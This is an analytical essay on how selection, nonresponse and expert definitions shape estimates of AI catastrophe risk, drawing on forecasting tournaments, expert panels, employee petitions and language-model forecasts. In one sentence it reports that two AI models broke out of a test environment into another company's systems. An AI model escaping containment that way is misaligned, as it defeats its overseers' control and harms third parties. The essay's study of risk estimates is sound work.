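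The sample included about ten safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship program in Cambridge that also funded the study. They were far less likely than other respondents to call the risks overstated. If they also knew the terms much better than everyone else, as seems likely, they could account for most of the stronger correlation of −0.23. They had also chosen to work in safety, so their views may not result from knowing the terms.

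Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether familiarity or concern came first. A third factor, such as having friends in the field, could cause both. The AI Impacts finding that people who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates has the same problem. In Field's survey, nonresponse could also have strengthened the link, and Field acknowledges that self-selection is possible. If people took part because they were interested in safety research or worried about AI, the uninformed and unconcerned might have answered more or less often than the informed skeptics, but nobody knows which.

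In one part of the study, Field did separate learning from selection by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, so reading one is a poor substitute for years of study.

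### Following people from before they enter

Researchers could tell learning from selection by asking people for their estimates before they enter the field and every year afterward. In the model, newcomers' median estimate starts and stays at 20% under pure selection, but rises gradually from 5% to 20% under pure learning. The study would have to keep following people who leave, because the field's median can also rise if unconcerned people quit.

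The study would also need a comparison group, since a dramatic year in AI could worry everyone. An AI safety training program could provide one if it had more good applicants than places and chose among them by lottery. The winners and losers would start with similar opinions, so any later difference in their average estimates would come from taking part.

That difference still might not come from good arguments. People who spend a year among worried colleagues may adopt their estimates to fit in. To test for this, researchers could give some participants the best arguments against AI catastrophe as well as those for it, and see whether their concern lasts.

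The closest evidence comes from interviews in early 2022 in which Vael Gates presented standard arguments about AI risk to 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Five or six months later, 82 of the 86 people contacted again replied, and 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This suggests that hearing the arguments changes some researchers' minds. But Gates had no comparison group, the researchers had agreed to be interviewed, and they reported the effect to the person who had tried to persuade them.

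### People who build AI and people who avoid the subject

Selection could also lower estimates. People who think AI may well kill everyone have a strong reason not to help build it, so those who do build it may be more likely to think the danger is remote. Some top researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year, according to Fortune (2025), which gives them a motive not to look closely at reasons to quit.

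If those of the same 100,000 people who give at least 10% are half as likely as the others to take a job building AI, about 52% of the builders come from the group that says 1%, so their median is 1%. The drop from 5% is this large partly because the model includes no estimates between 1% and 5%, but the direction doesn't depend on that. Builders could therefore have a low median and safety researchers a high one even if neither group knew more than the other.

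Building AI attracts people who worry about it as well as optimists. Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful has more reason to find the work both exciting and frightening, and some people join AI companies to make the technology safer. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but only 18 respondents worked in industry.

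Money is a weaker explanation for the safety researchers' estimates. Their jobs depend on other people taking the risk seriously, which gives them some incentive to exaggerate it. But machine-learning experts could make more money outside safety research.

Critics who avoid the subject are the least visible group. A researcher who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy is unlikely to spend years writing papers arguing against it, and may refuse to discuss it for fear of making it seem respectable. Polls of people who work on AI risk therefore miss many of the idea's strongest critics. Their silence can't be counted as an estimate of zero, because some reject the question and others have never considered it.

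### Estimates that people volunteer

When people volunteer estimates, there is no list of everyone who could have given one. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives a hypothetical example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others have no reason to, so a reader who collects predictions from these books will find only the early ones. Similarly, people who put the chance of AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand rarely announce it.

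People with very high estimates may also keep quiet because they don't want to start a panic or look like cranks. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his statement and two colleagues' replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with Coxon and gave the estimate mentioned earlier of a more than 10% chance within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

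That week Paul Christiano, who had defended the AI Impacts survey against its critics, also warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but he gave no number (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Other volunteered estimates vary widely. Scribner lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and the prominent skeptic Yann LeCun as saying only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

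Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. This explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he had just quit. VandeHei and Allen add that dozens of people inside the companies, who see models the public hasn't, have sounded increasingly worried in private. That access is a good reason to take their opinions seriously, but the reporters' contacts are also a selected group. The three statements made that evening aren't independent evidence either, since two were replies to the first.

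Anthropic had about 5,600 people listed on LinkedIn that summer. Three public statements are compatible with almost any distribution of opinion among the rest. Marks's claim about seniority covers many more people, but it is his impression of his colleagues, and Bensinger's failed prediction is a reason to be cautious about such impressions. An anonymous poll of the whole staff could test Marks's claim.

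Petitions collect far more names. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of development, but gives no probability of catastrophe.

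Signing it therefore reveals little about a person's estimate. People who say 1% and people who say 60% could both sign as a precaution. In *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of the signers, says they don't want a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google researcher who thought deliberately slowing progress might do more harm than good, but who signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

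About 4% of employees signed, according to a count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that compares the signatures with the companies' LinkedIn headcounts. The share was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% among Google's AI staff. Like the 5% for the survey of language researchers, these aren't response rates, and employees had no way to register disagreement. The other 96% include people who disagreed, people who never heard of the letter and people who agreed but didn't want to sign. Almost a quarter of the early signers stayed anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), so some people clearly saw a downside to giving their names.

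The signatures still show that at least several hundred people at Anthropic, including its chief executive, were willing to endorse the warning, so this concern isn't confined to outsiders. The total number willing to endorse it could be higher.

Signature counts also depend heavily on what the statement says. In October 2025 another public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted only 6 current Anthropic employees, 4 from OpenAI and 5 from Google DeepMind among its signers. Nine months later, 546 people at Anthropic and 350 at OpenAI signed the milder statement. Some may have become more worried by then, especially after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems that July. But the new statement didn't call for anyone to stop, and both employers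 publicly supported it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

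## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

People who sign a petition or volunteer an estimate choose when to speak and about what. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruits participants beforehand, sorts them into groups and asks them all the same question at the same time, so differences between groups can't come from the wording or the date. They can still come from who agreed to take part, and taking part demands much more than a fifteen-minute survey does.

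### Who entered the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organizers recruited experts by writing to university departments, research labs and organizations working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements. The 80 they chose included 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. The other 15 were general experts, who study long-run risks to humanity.

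There is no response rate for the experts, because nobody knows how many people saw an advertisement and ignored it. But they were clearly an unusual group. In the previous year, 44% had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Forty-two percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

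The tournament then took months of work. Hadshar describes four stages, over which participants revised their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. They could earn money for finishing and for doing well, but 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Superforecasters routinely enter forecasting contests, but giving up that much time to debate catastrophic risks with strangers is an unusual choice for a biologist or an AI researcher. People who delete survey invitations, for example, would probably not apply. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who took part were more open than most to unorthodox ideas, and so perhaps readier to accept arguments for AI catastrophe.

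About 17 of the 89 superforecasters dropped out early, but the median for extinction from AI includes forecasts from 88 of the 89. The medians therefore lost fewer answers than the dropout rates suggest, though people who left early had probably put less thought into their answers.

People who skipped the tournament's closing survey had already given forecasts, so their earlier views are known, unlike those of nonrespondents in most studies. Of the 29 AI experts who forecast the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, 21 answered the closing survey. The median tournament forecast was 3% among all 29 experts and 2% among those 21. Among superforecasters, it was 0.38% for all 88 and 0.225% for the 78 who answered. In both groups, the people who skipped the survey tended to give higher estimates, the opposite of what critics of AI surveys suspect. However, only eight experts and ten superforecasters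 skipped it, and all of them had volunteered for the tournament.

### How firm the medians are

These are the tournament's median probabilities that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | People | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 35th to 54th lowest answer |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 24 | 2% | 7th to 18th lowest answer |
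| AI experts | 29 | 3% | 9th to 21st lowest answer |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 4th to 12th lowest answer |

The intervals assume that each group is a random sample from a larger population of similar people, and that all the nuclear, biological and general experts answered. Each person sampled is as likely to answer below that population's median as above it. In a sample of 29, between 9 and 20 people will answer below the median about 98% of the time, so the median will fall between the 9th and 21st lowest answers equally often. For the 29 AI experts, that range includes 13 answers.

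The closing survey helps convert these ranks to percentages. In it, 21 of the 29 AI experts had a median of 2%, so at least 11 gave 2% or less. The interval around the full group's 3% therefore extends down to 2% or lower, and chance alone could explain the difference between the AI experts and the nuclear and biological experts. The general experts' 4.75% is no more precise, because there were only 15 of them.

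The gap between AI experts and superforecasters is much larger, about eightfold, and similar gaps appear on other subjects. Nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause, while superforecasters gave 1%.

People may go into nuclear risk or AI safety because they already take the danger seriously. Superforecasters may have learned to give dramatic events low probabilities, which usually improves accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that simple algorithms did well on the tournament's early questions, partly because many of those questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It also reports no correlation between short-run accuracy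 and beliefs about existential risk.

Knowledge of AI seems to explain little of the gap. The nuclear and biological experts don't specialize in AI, but their median was still about five times the superforecasters'. Like the AI experts, they have a professional interest in disasters. The pattern therefore fits selection into the study of extreme risks better than special knowledge of AI, though the groups are too small to be sure.

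Effective altruists could have raised the AI experts' median. Suppose that 12 of the 29 experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, and that they gave the 12 highest answers. Without them, the median would be the 9th lowest of the original answers. That is also the lower end of the interval for chance, so even under this extreme assumption, removing them would lower the median no further than an unlucky draw of experts could.

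### Prizes for predicting other people

Because the organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, they used a method called reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best got the highest scores. The idea is that predicting what careful people will conclude takes much the same thinking as answering the question itself.

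Participants with higher scores gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the 3% median for all AI experts. Anyone who trusts the scores would conclude that 3% is far too high.

But that top fifth contains five people, so its median is one person's answer. With a random sample of five, even the range from the lowest answer to the highest misses the population's median about 6% of the time. Knowing the other participants also helps forecasters score well. Superforecasters beat experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

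The scoring method may favor whichever opinion is more common. The organizers found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. Most people assume that others think much as they do. In a tournament where most participants gave low numbers, that assumption lowers the scores of worried people and raises those of unworried people, regardless of who is right about AI.

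The choice of forecasters matters as much as the choice of experts. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong competition results, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. That estimate, from 13 people, is more than sixty times the superforecasters' median for extinction, though it also includes takeovers that don't cause extinction.

For a later study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for their opposing views. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The study was designed to find out why people disagree, so these estimates shouldn't be read as the views of experts and forecasters in general.

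### A panel that answers every month

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) takes less time at once but runs for longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly monthly surveys of five or six questions, beginning in June 2025. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year. Superforecasters receive half as much and spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts.

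The target population is prominent people whom a policymaker might consult. The lists include highly cited AI scientists, people who wrote top-rated conference papers, leading economists, contributors to the largest AI models and researchers at think tanks. A student with one conference paper, who gets full weight in the AI Impacts survey, would usually not be invited. People on the lists could recommend others, and the form asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a sensible precaution against filling the panel with like-minded people.

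| Group | People on the lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy staff | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |

About 7% of the listed experts took part, half the response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The full panel had 339 experts, which differs from the number of listed experts who took part because some joined by other routes and some changed category. Nonresponse could have distorted the experts' median, but it can hardly have distorted the superforecasters', because nearly all of those invited joined. The roughly 1,400 members of the public were also a selected group, since most had already completed the institute's longer studies.

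Unlike the surveys of conference authors, LEAP measured how participation differed between people likely to be concerned about AI and everyone else. Murphy and colleagues classified 14% of their original invitees and 28% of respondents as having ties to effective altruism. By the selection-ratio formula, people with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without them. Christiano had said he would be surprised by a ratio of even 2 between concerned and unconcerned researchers.

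That doesn't refute him, because he was discussing a different survey with a vague invitation, and a tie to effective altruism isn't an opinion about AI. The classification is deliberately broad and includes anyone whose employer has taken money from the movement and anyone who works on AI safety. Some of the difference also comes from whom the organizers invited later, such as staff at the research group Epoch AI, who weren't in the original 14%. But the difference does show that a ratio above 2 can arise when a study requires a lot of work and many of the people invited know who is behind it.

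The panel also underrepresents the people who see new models first. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 0.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees. Some panelists skip questions because they have inside information.

The institute weights the answers to correct for both imbalances, and for traits such as age and experience. Murphy and colleagues found that reducing the weight of effective altruists to match their share of the invitees made no meaningful difference to the results. But their check covered the first three surveys, which asked about topics such as robot taxis, electricity use and mathematics benchmarks. Ties to effective altruism are probably much more strongly related to opinions about catastrophe than to opinions about those topics.

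Even there, this correction could move a median only a limited amount. If every respondent with such ties answered above the panel's median, halving their share from 28% to 14% would move the median from the 50th lowest answer in every hundred to about the 42nd. The correction also cannot account for selection by level of worry among people without such ties.

Retention has been good since the early surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 82% of those who completed at least one of the first three surveys. The share was 97% for superforecasters and 75% for industry staff. The number of experts who responded fell by 4% between the second and third surveys.

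A panel also keeps the earlier answers of people who leave, so researchers can compare those answers with the ones from people who stay. This is easier when questions are repeated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeated question, on AI's impact on society by 2040.

### Why accuracy prizes do little for small probabilities

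LEAP rewards accurate forecasts on questions that resolve. For yes-or-no questions it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so reporting honestly gives the best expected score.

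The penalty for dishonesty or carelessness is close to zero when the believed and reported probabilities are both small. Someone who believes 20% and says 50% adds 0.09 to their expected score. Someone who believes 0.1% and says 5% adds only 0.0024, although they have overstated the risk fiftyfold. So even if the panel could resolve its catastrophe questions tomorrow, this rule would give experts little financial reason to choose carefully between 0.1% and 5%.

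### The latest catastrophe forecasts

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked for the chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe. It defined a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, or more than 800 million people. This definition includes disasters from which humanity could recover and excludes permanent disempowerment without mass death, so it differs from defining an AI catastrophe as a permanent loss.

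The XPT asked about almost the same event, so its 2022 medians can be compared with the panel's. The Forecasting Research Institute published the overall LEAP figures in a September 2026 post and the figures that assume slow or rapid progress in its report on the survey.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
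| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the LEAP experts' medians are less than half those of the XPT's AI experts. Differences in who took part seem to explain this better than experts changing their minds. AI advanced enormously between 2022 and 2026, and LEAP's own forecasts imply that faster progress means more danger, so experts who changed their minds would more likely have raised their estimates. The XPT's experts had volunteered to spend months debating existential risk, while LEAP looked for prominent people and gives economists a quarter of the weight.

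The panel's 5% also resembles the AI Impacts median, but it refers to a less extreme event. In the XPT, AI experts thought a catastrophe on this scale was four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters thought it was five to six times as likely. If the LEAP experts see a similar ratio, their 5% corresponds to about a 1% chance of extinction by 2100.

The experts' median for 2100 changes fivefold with the assumed speed of AI progress, about as much as it differs between the XPT's two groups. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will improve. How likely the panel thinks rapid progress is remains unclear, because its first survey asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute originally presented as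 a 23% chance. However, a person could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a few colleagues to call it rapid. The institute revised its wording after readers objected, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Groups that answered the same question

In the ninth survey, experts, superforecasters and the public estimated the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster was more pessimistic than the median expert, at 70% compared with 62%, and the median member of the public said 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both give a 50% chance that it happens by 2035.

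Superforecasters don't assign low probabilities to every danger from AI. Past industrial accidents and cyberattacks provide some basis for estimating the probability of AI disasters of similar size, and two groups that start from similar records may well reach similar answers. No such record exists for AI killing a tenth of humanity, so forecasters have to rely more on judgment.

The public's lower figure counts against the idea that people fear AI because they know little about it. The members of the public who took part were also unusually diligent, but Murphy and colleagues found that they expected slower progress than the experts did on most questions, which may be enough to explain why they expected less harm.

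Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four expert groups (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff), and few were statistically significant. That result comes from the first three surveys, which covered the progress and use of AI, so it may not carry over to catastrophe. In the XPT, the forecasters most concerned about AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so people can agree about AI in the next year and still disagree widely about the end of the century. LEAP's headline median weights the four groups equally, so it would hide any disagreement about catastrophe between policy researchers and economists.

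### Forecasts by language models

On September 11, 2026, the institute launched its newest panel, which consists of language models instead of people. Its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, publishes the median of the models' probabilities for various disasters. The panel has no nonresponse because the models produce an estimate for every question, however many dates and thresholds the institute includes.

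The first median probabilities of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with AI as its immediate cause, were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 medians are more than double the LEAP experts' estimates.

The sampling frame is a ranking of models by general capability. The dashboard takes the four highest-scoring eligible models, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. So the median came from two companies' models, and both companies have published a good deal about the dangers of AI.

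With only four respondents, a single model can change the median a lot. For 2050, the answers ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must have answered between 4.5% and 7.5%. Replacing any of the three higher models with another that answered 1.5% would lower the median to between 3% and 4.5%. Under the dashboard's rule, new models will keep replacing old ones, so the published risk could jump because a model was replaced, even if the world had become no more dangerous.

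The models also learned from human writing, where people who worry about AI catastrophe are heavily overrepresented because those who think it absurd seldom write about it. The training text probably includes many of the surveys and volunteered estimates that the dashboard might seem to check. A model that answers 6% may have reasoned its way to that figure or produced a rough average of the estimates in that text. Repeating the question would not make its answers more independent of those sources.

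The institute takes the forecasts seriously mainly because a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result means a model's estimate deserves about as much attention as a superforecaster's. But the benchmark can score only questions that have already resolved, so the models, like the superforecasters in 2022, have a good record on short-range questions and no record on questions about the end of the century.

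## What qualifies someone as an expert on this question

Structural engineers can judge whether a bridge is safe because they have studied bridges that stood and bridges that fell. Nobody has been able to study AI catastrophes that way, so it is unclear who counts as an expert on how likely one is. Four qualifications could reasonably count: technical knowledge of AI, a record of accurate forecasts, close study of the arguments about the risk, and having no stake in the answer.

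Machine-learning researchers qualify as experts if the criterion is technical knowledge. They know how AI systems learn and fail, and whether a future system could escape human control is partly an engineering question. Grace and colleagues argue that researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess because they are familiar with the technology and its past progress. The researchers' median estimate is about 5%, far above the superforecasters' estimate and far below the safety researchers'.

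People can understand a subject thoroughly and still be bad at estimating probabilities about it, and only a record of past forecasts can show who these people are. This is the argument for relying on superforecasters, and doing so lowers the estimate to about 0.4%.

If expertise means having studied the arguments closely, safety researchers have the strongest claim to it. Most AI researchers have never looked at these arguments in detail, much as most doctors have never treated a particular rare disease. Choosing experts by this criterion raises the estimate, to 25% in the case of the February 2026 summit. Among conference authors in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also higher for those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" (9%) than for those who had thought about it little (5%). As with safety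 researchers, studying the arguments may have raised their estimates, or people with higher estimates may have been more likely to study the arguments.

Independence matters for the same reason that a drug company shouldn't be the only judge of its own drug. O'Donovan and colleagues say we should be skeptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. An independence requirement rules out employees of AI companies and, on a strict reading, safety researchers. It favors academics and forecasters with no ties to either group.

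Excluding safety researchers would lower the estimate. Excluding industry researchers might change little, since they and academics both had a median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey. However, many industry researchers don't work for companies building the most advanced AI. It is also hard to find people who are independent and have studied these arguments closely, because few people spend years on them unless somebody pays them to.

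### A stricter definition in climate science

Survey results on climate change also depend on who counts as an expert. In *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked more than 3,000 earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Overall, 82% said yes. Among climate specialists who had published most of their recent papers on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) said yes. Among economic geologists, who study resources such as ores and oil, 47% did.

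Climate specialists chose their field too, so selection could account for some of that difference. But temperature records and well-tested physics support their answer, and anyone can check it without relying on how many specialists agree.

Climate scientists who met the strictest definition of an expert were nearly unanimous. In AI, selecting the people who have studied the risk most closely raises the median estimate, but their estimates still differ widely, as the February summit showed.

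### How specialists and superforecasters have done

The best-known evidence that specialists forecast poorly comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped organize the XPT. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions were about whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. The experts did about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue.

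In Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts, specialists were no better at forecasting in their own field than experts from other fields were. People who explained most events with one big idea did worse than people who drew on many, and did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty. This is a good reason not to treat knowledge as forecasting skill, but AI researchers might do better than Tetlock's experts because they are forecasting a technology they build.

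The XPT tested that directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, in its review of the resolved questions, reports how much probability each group gave in 2022 to four AI results that later happened. Three were scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
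|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in AI, so they are better treated as one piece of evidence that favors the experts by a factor of two or three. If the results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

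The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the cost of green hydrogen. They may expect more change in their own fields than superforecasters do, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

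A language model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark and may be as good at forecasting as they are. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models haven't equaled superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites forecasting competitions on Metaculus, where professional forecasters have kept a large lead over the models. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but that doesn't affect the competition results.

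If the institute is right, language models and superforecasters have equally good short-range forecasting records but disagree about catastrophe. The models' median probability that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters' median from 2022. Part of that gap may come from the four years between the forecasts. Still, choosing people or models by their forecasting record does not produce a single estimate.

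### A forecast about mathematics

The 2023 AI Impacts survey also asked for forecasts that can now be checked against events. One question concerned mathematical problems that have stayed open for many years, including the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. It asked when an AI that received a list of such problems would be able to "solve one without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues found that the respondents' combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2050, 27 years after the survey. The respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years earlier.

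In 2026 AI solved several problems of this kind, sometimes with human help. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about prime numbers, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). That proof doesn't meet the survey's condition. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, describing how he guided the approach until the company's AI pulled ahead near the end.

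OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the flow of fluids, comes closer. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen (Live Science, September 2026; KDnuggets, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*). If people supplied the method, this solution doesn't meet the condition either.

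The clearest case of AI working alone concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. Anthropic (October 2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models found the core of a much faster method with no human input. The result refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a roughly 25-year-old conjecture. OpenAI's AI also refuted it, with a computer-checked proof that Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A strict reader could object that the conjecture belongs to theoretical computer science, or that the core of a method is not a complete solution.

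Even so, 2050 was much too late. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could choose to do it and succeed within a year, and after the results of 2026 it is hard to argue that no lab could. The forecast missed by about 24 years. The expected 20-year gap was also wrong, because even if AI could already write a bestseller on the day the survey closed, that was only three years before it could do the mathematics.

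A 50% chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early result can't prove that the forecast was unreasonable. The date also depends on how the survey asked. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows how large this effect was for the question about machines doing every task. The median answer was 20 years away when the survey asked for the year with a 50% chance, but when it asked for the chance within 40 years, the median answer was still only 50%. But even half of the 27-year forecast for the mathematics problem would have been about a decade too late.

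### From AI progress to catastrophe

The best argument for using forecasters' record on AI progress to judge their forecasts of catastrophe is that the danger depends on how fast AI improves. LEAP's experts gave a much higher chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid than if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute found a smaller effect over a shorter period, using forecasts from language models. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that AI in March 2027 would be more capable than they had forecast. People who underestimate progress will therefore tend to underestimate the risk, and superforecasters badly underestimated progress.

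This can correct only part of an estimate. Suppose someone accepts LEAP's estimates of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and gives slow progress an 80% chance and rapid progress 20%. Their overall estimate should be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. Reversing the two chances raises it to 8.4%. Even going from certainty about slow progress to certainty about rapid progress multiplies the estimate by only five.

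Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3% and far below the safety researchers' 25%. The rest of the disagreement is mostly about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it. Forecasting a test score well is little evidence of good judgment on either question.

A forecaster's record might still reveal a general habit, such as assuming that next year will look like this one. Forecasters with that habit score well on most short-range questions but would miss an unprecedented catastrophe, while those who expect dramatic change would overestimate many dangers. The XPT data can't show which habit is worse here, because short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risk.

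More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answer will be useful evidence about who understands AI progress, but it won't give either group a track record of predicting catastrophes.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

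Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on any group's estimate. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but no past events are similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop. Forecasters have only their own judgment, and a government can't use that to justify its policies to the citizens they affect.

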